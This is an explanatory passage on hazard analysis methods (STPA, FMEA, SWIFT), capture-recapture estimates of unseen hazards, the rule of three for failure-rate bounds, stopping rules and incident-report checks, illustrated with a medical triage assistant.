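The researchers calculated STPA's recall of 0.443 by dividing the number of safety requirements it found by the total that all three methods reported. Recall normally means the share of existing items that a method finds, so this figure does not mean that STPA found 44% of the existing safety requirements. The three methods' figures add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods found the same requirement or the total counts shared requirements more than once. The figures therefore show only that STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA, in 23% more time.

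The figures for types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, are more useful here. STPA did best, but on average it missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so experts might do better with all three.

The length of a hazard list is a poor guide to its completeness. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 hazard analyses, and the FMEAs of the ordinary treatment pathway listed from 11 to 216 failures. Some of that range probably comes from how finely the teams divided failures into entries. In London, for example, the SWIFT entry "Patient is unaware of invite" covered two entries in the FMEA. Different methods also produce different kinds of entry. An American team analysing radiosurgery got 132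 failure modes from FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios from STPA.

### Estimating how many hazards both teams missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a later catch has marks, they infer that they marked about half of the fish in the lake.

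Suppose that team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If team B was equally likely to find any hazard, it also found about half of all the hazards that exist, so there are about 100. In general,

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of hazards on both. The teams have found 70 different hazards between them (40 + 50 − 20), so the estimate is that 30 remain unseen. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 76 to 121 for the total.

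The main assumption is usually wrong, because some hazards are obvious. Any two triage teams will list "the assistant misses a heart attack". Obvious hazards increase the overlap without showing that either team is good at finding the rest. If any team would have listed 10 of the 20 shared hazards, the calculation should cover only the others. It then gives 30 × 40 / 10 = 120, plus the 10 obvious ones, or 130 in total. That leaves 60 unseen hazards, twice as many as before. If 15 of the 20 were obvious, there would be 120 unseen.

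The estimate can also be too high if the two teams, say nurses and software engineers, look for such different things that their lists hardly overlap. The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks, about 80 of which neither workshop had found. The same formula gives about 260 if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count as full. The two researchers who did the matching agreed only moderately at first (kappa 0.48).

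The calculation can't account for hazards that neither team could have found. The London diagram left out communication with GPs, so more workshops using it would probably have missed that subject too, and the estimate would not have included it. A low estimate of unseen hazards is therefore not a good reason to stop looking, though a high one is a good reason to continue. Two teams may agree because they have found nearly everything or because they share a blind spot, as language models from different companies seem to.

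### What 300 conversations without a failure show

A team can also estimate how often the assistant fails without counting hazards. If it fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is 300, this probability is 5% if *p* is about 1%. So if the team sees no failures in 300 conversations, it can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

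This bound includes failures from hazards that nobody listed, as long as the reviewers would recognise those failures. If a judge model that checks only for listed hazards does the reviewing, the bound no longer covers them.

The bound applies only to the kind of conversation the team sampled. In all 300 test cases in the constructed example, the patient gave every fact before asking for advice, so the results can at best put an upper bound on the failure rate for patients who do the same.

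A random sample of real conversations would include only a few patients who mention an important fact late, like the woman on warfarin. If a late fact should change the advice in 1 conversation in 100, a sample of 300 will contain about three such conversations. Even if the assistant handles all three correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in such conversations is 63%, so it could still mishandle most late facts. To lower that bound to 1%, the team would need a separate sample of about 300 conversations with late facts, all handled correctly.

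The conversations also have to be independent. If a team writes 30 cases and words each one in ten ways, but the wording hardly affects the answers, it learns little more from the 300 conversations than it would from 30. The bound would then be nearly 10%.

A bound of 1% may also be much too high for triage. A service that advises 1,000 people a day could have up to ten failures a day. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations fails, the team would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the team finds one failure in its 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Fixing that failure and running the same 300 conversations again doesn't bring the bound back to 1%, because the team has adjusted the assistant to suit those conversations.

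### When to stop looking, and whom to ask

Many teams probably stop when their time runs out. Potts and colleagues set the length of both workshops in advance, and nine of the ten participants said afterwards that they had needed more time. But hazard analysis can already take a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical FMEA in healthcare, based on averages of eight people and eight meetings of an hour and a half.

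A team can better judge when to stop looking for hazards by bringing in people who haven't seen the list. Applying every guideword shows only that the team followed the procedure, and a meeting that produces nothing new may just mean that those people have run out of ideas. If the London service had stopped after the SWIFT workshop, it would have had 61 risks and no obvious reason to expect the 42 more that the next five people added.

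A practical rule would be to continue until a new group, working separately, adds no hazard with the highest severity rating. The rule ignores lesser hazards because people can keep thinking of minor problems almost indefinitely. The team should agree on the rule before it starts, since a tired team will be tempted to decide that its list is long enough. Meeting the rule doesn't prove that the team has found every severe hazard. Potts and colleagues call it an open question how much risk analysis is enough.

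The rule works badly if the new group resembles the old one. Potts and colleagues deliberately matched their two groups, which made the comparison fairer but probably left both with similar gaps. The service's governance board had discussed two subjects that were largely missing from the workshops, the choice of blood-testing machine and whether the rooms were suitable. The board included doctors, staff from other services and patient representatives. It also met several times a year, so it had more chances to think of these subjects.

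In Hindmarsh and colleagues' review, physicists took part in 92% of the radiotherapy analyses, physicians in 75% and external experts in 38%. The review's summary of who took part doesn't mention patients. In an analysis of a triage assistant, a fourth triage nurse would probably add less to the list of hazards than a doctor from the emergency department that receives the patients, an interpreter, or someone who takes several medicines and isn't sure what they are all for.

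Asking outsiders to comment on a finished list takes less of their time, but they may not reply. Shebl and colleagues sent the antibiotic teams' results to 56 staff who had been invited to the original meetings but hadn't taken part. Only three commented, all of them consultants. One pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, such as those in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

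New people will also raise subjects that seem outside the analysis. Potts and colleagues advise recording these and reviewing them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. A triage team that rejected "the patient's GP never sees the advice" as someone else's responsibility would repeat the London service's mistake.

### Checking the list against incidents

Incident reports can show that a list is incomplete. The antibiotic teams had missed the types of failure behind 9 of 22 reported incidents, though with so few incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 61%. Besides the omitted doses, the teams had overlooked that someone might prescribe the drug by the wrong route.

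These reports were a fairly weak test of the teams' lists, because the incidents that matched had caused minor harm or none. They don't show whether the teams had foreseen the failures that kill people. Reporting systems can also miss most harmful events, so a hazard that never appears in the reports may still be real. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records. Another study put the figure for prescribing errors at 1%.

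Triage errors are probably even harder to detect this way. A nurse can see from a gap on the chart that the previous nurse omitted a dose, but if an assistant wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the service that gave the advice may never hear about it, because the patient may recover by luck or go to a different hospital. The service would have to follow up a sample of patients to find such errors.

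Foote and colleagues describe a radiotherapy team that updated its FMEA after a year of treatments, using every reported safety event. Some of the original concerns did not apply, and several failures had not been on the list. Hindmarsh and colleagues' tables give 122 hazards for the team's first analysis and 111 for the later one. The list got shorter even though the team had found new failures, which is another reason not to judge completeness by length.

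Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams use incident reports and audits while writing their lists. This would have reminded the antibiotic teams about omitted doses. But once a team has used a report to write its list, it can't use the same report to test whether the list is complete. A service could therefore hold back its most recent year of reports and use them to check the finished list.

When an incident reveals a missing hazard, the team should add it to the list and look for others like it. For example, if a report shows that the assistant ignored a patient who mentioned warfarin after getting advice, the team should also check what happens when a patient mentions insulin, a pregnancy or a recent operation at that point.
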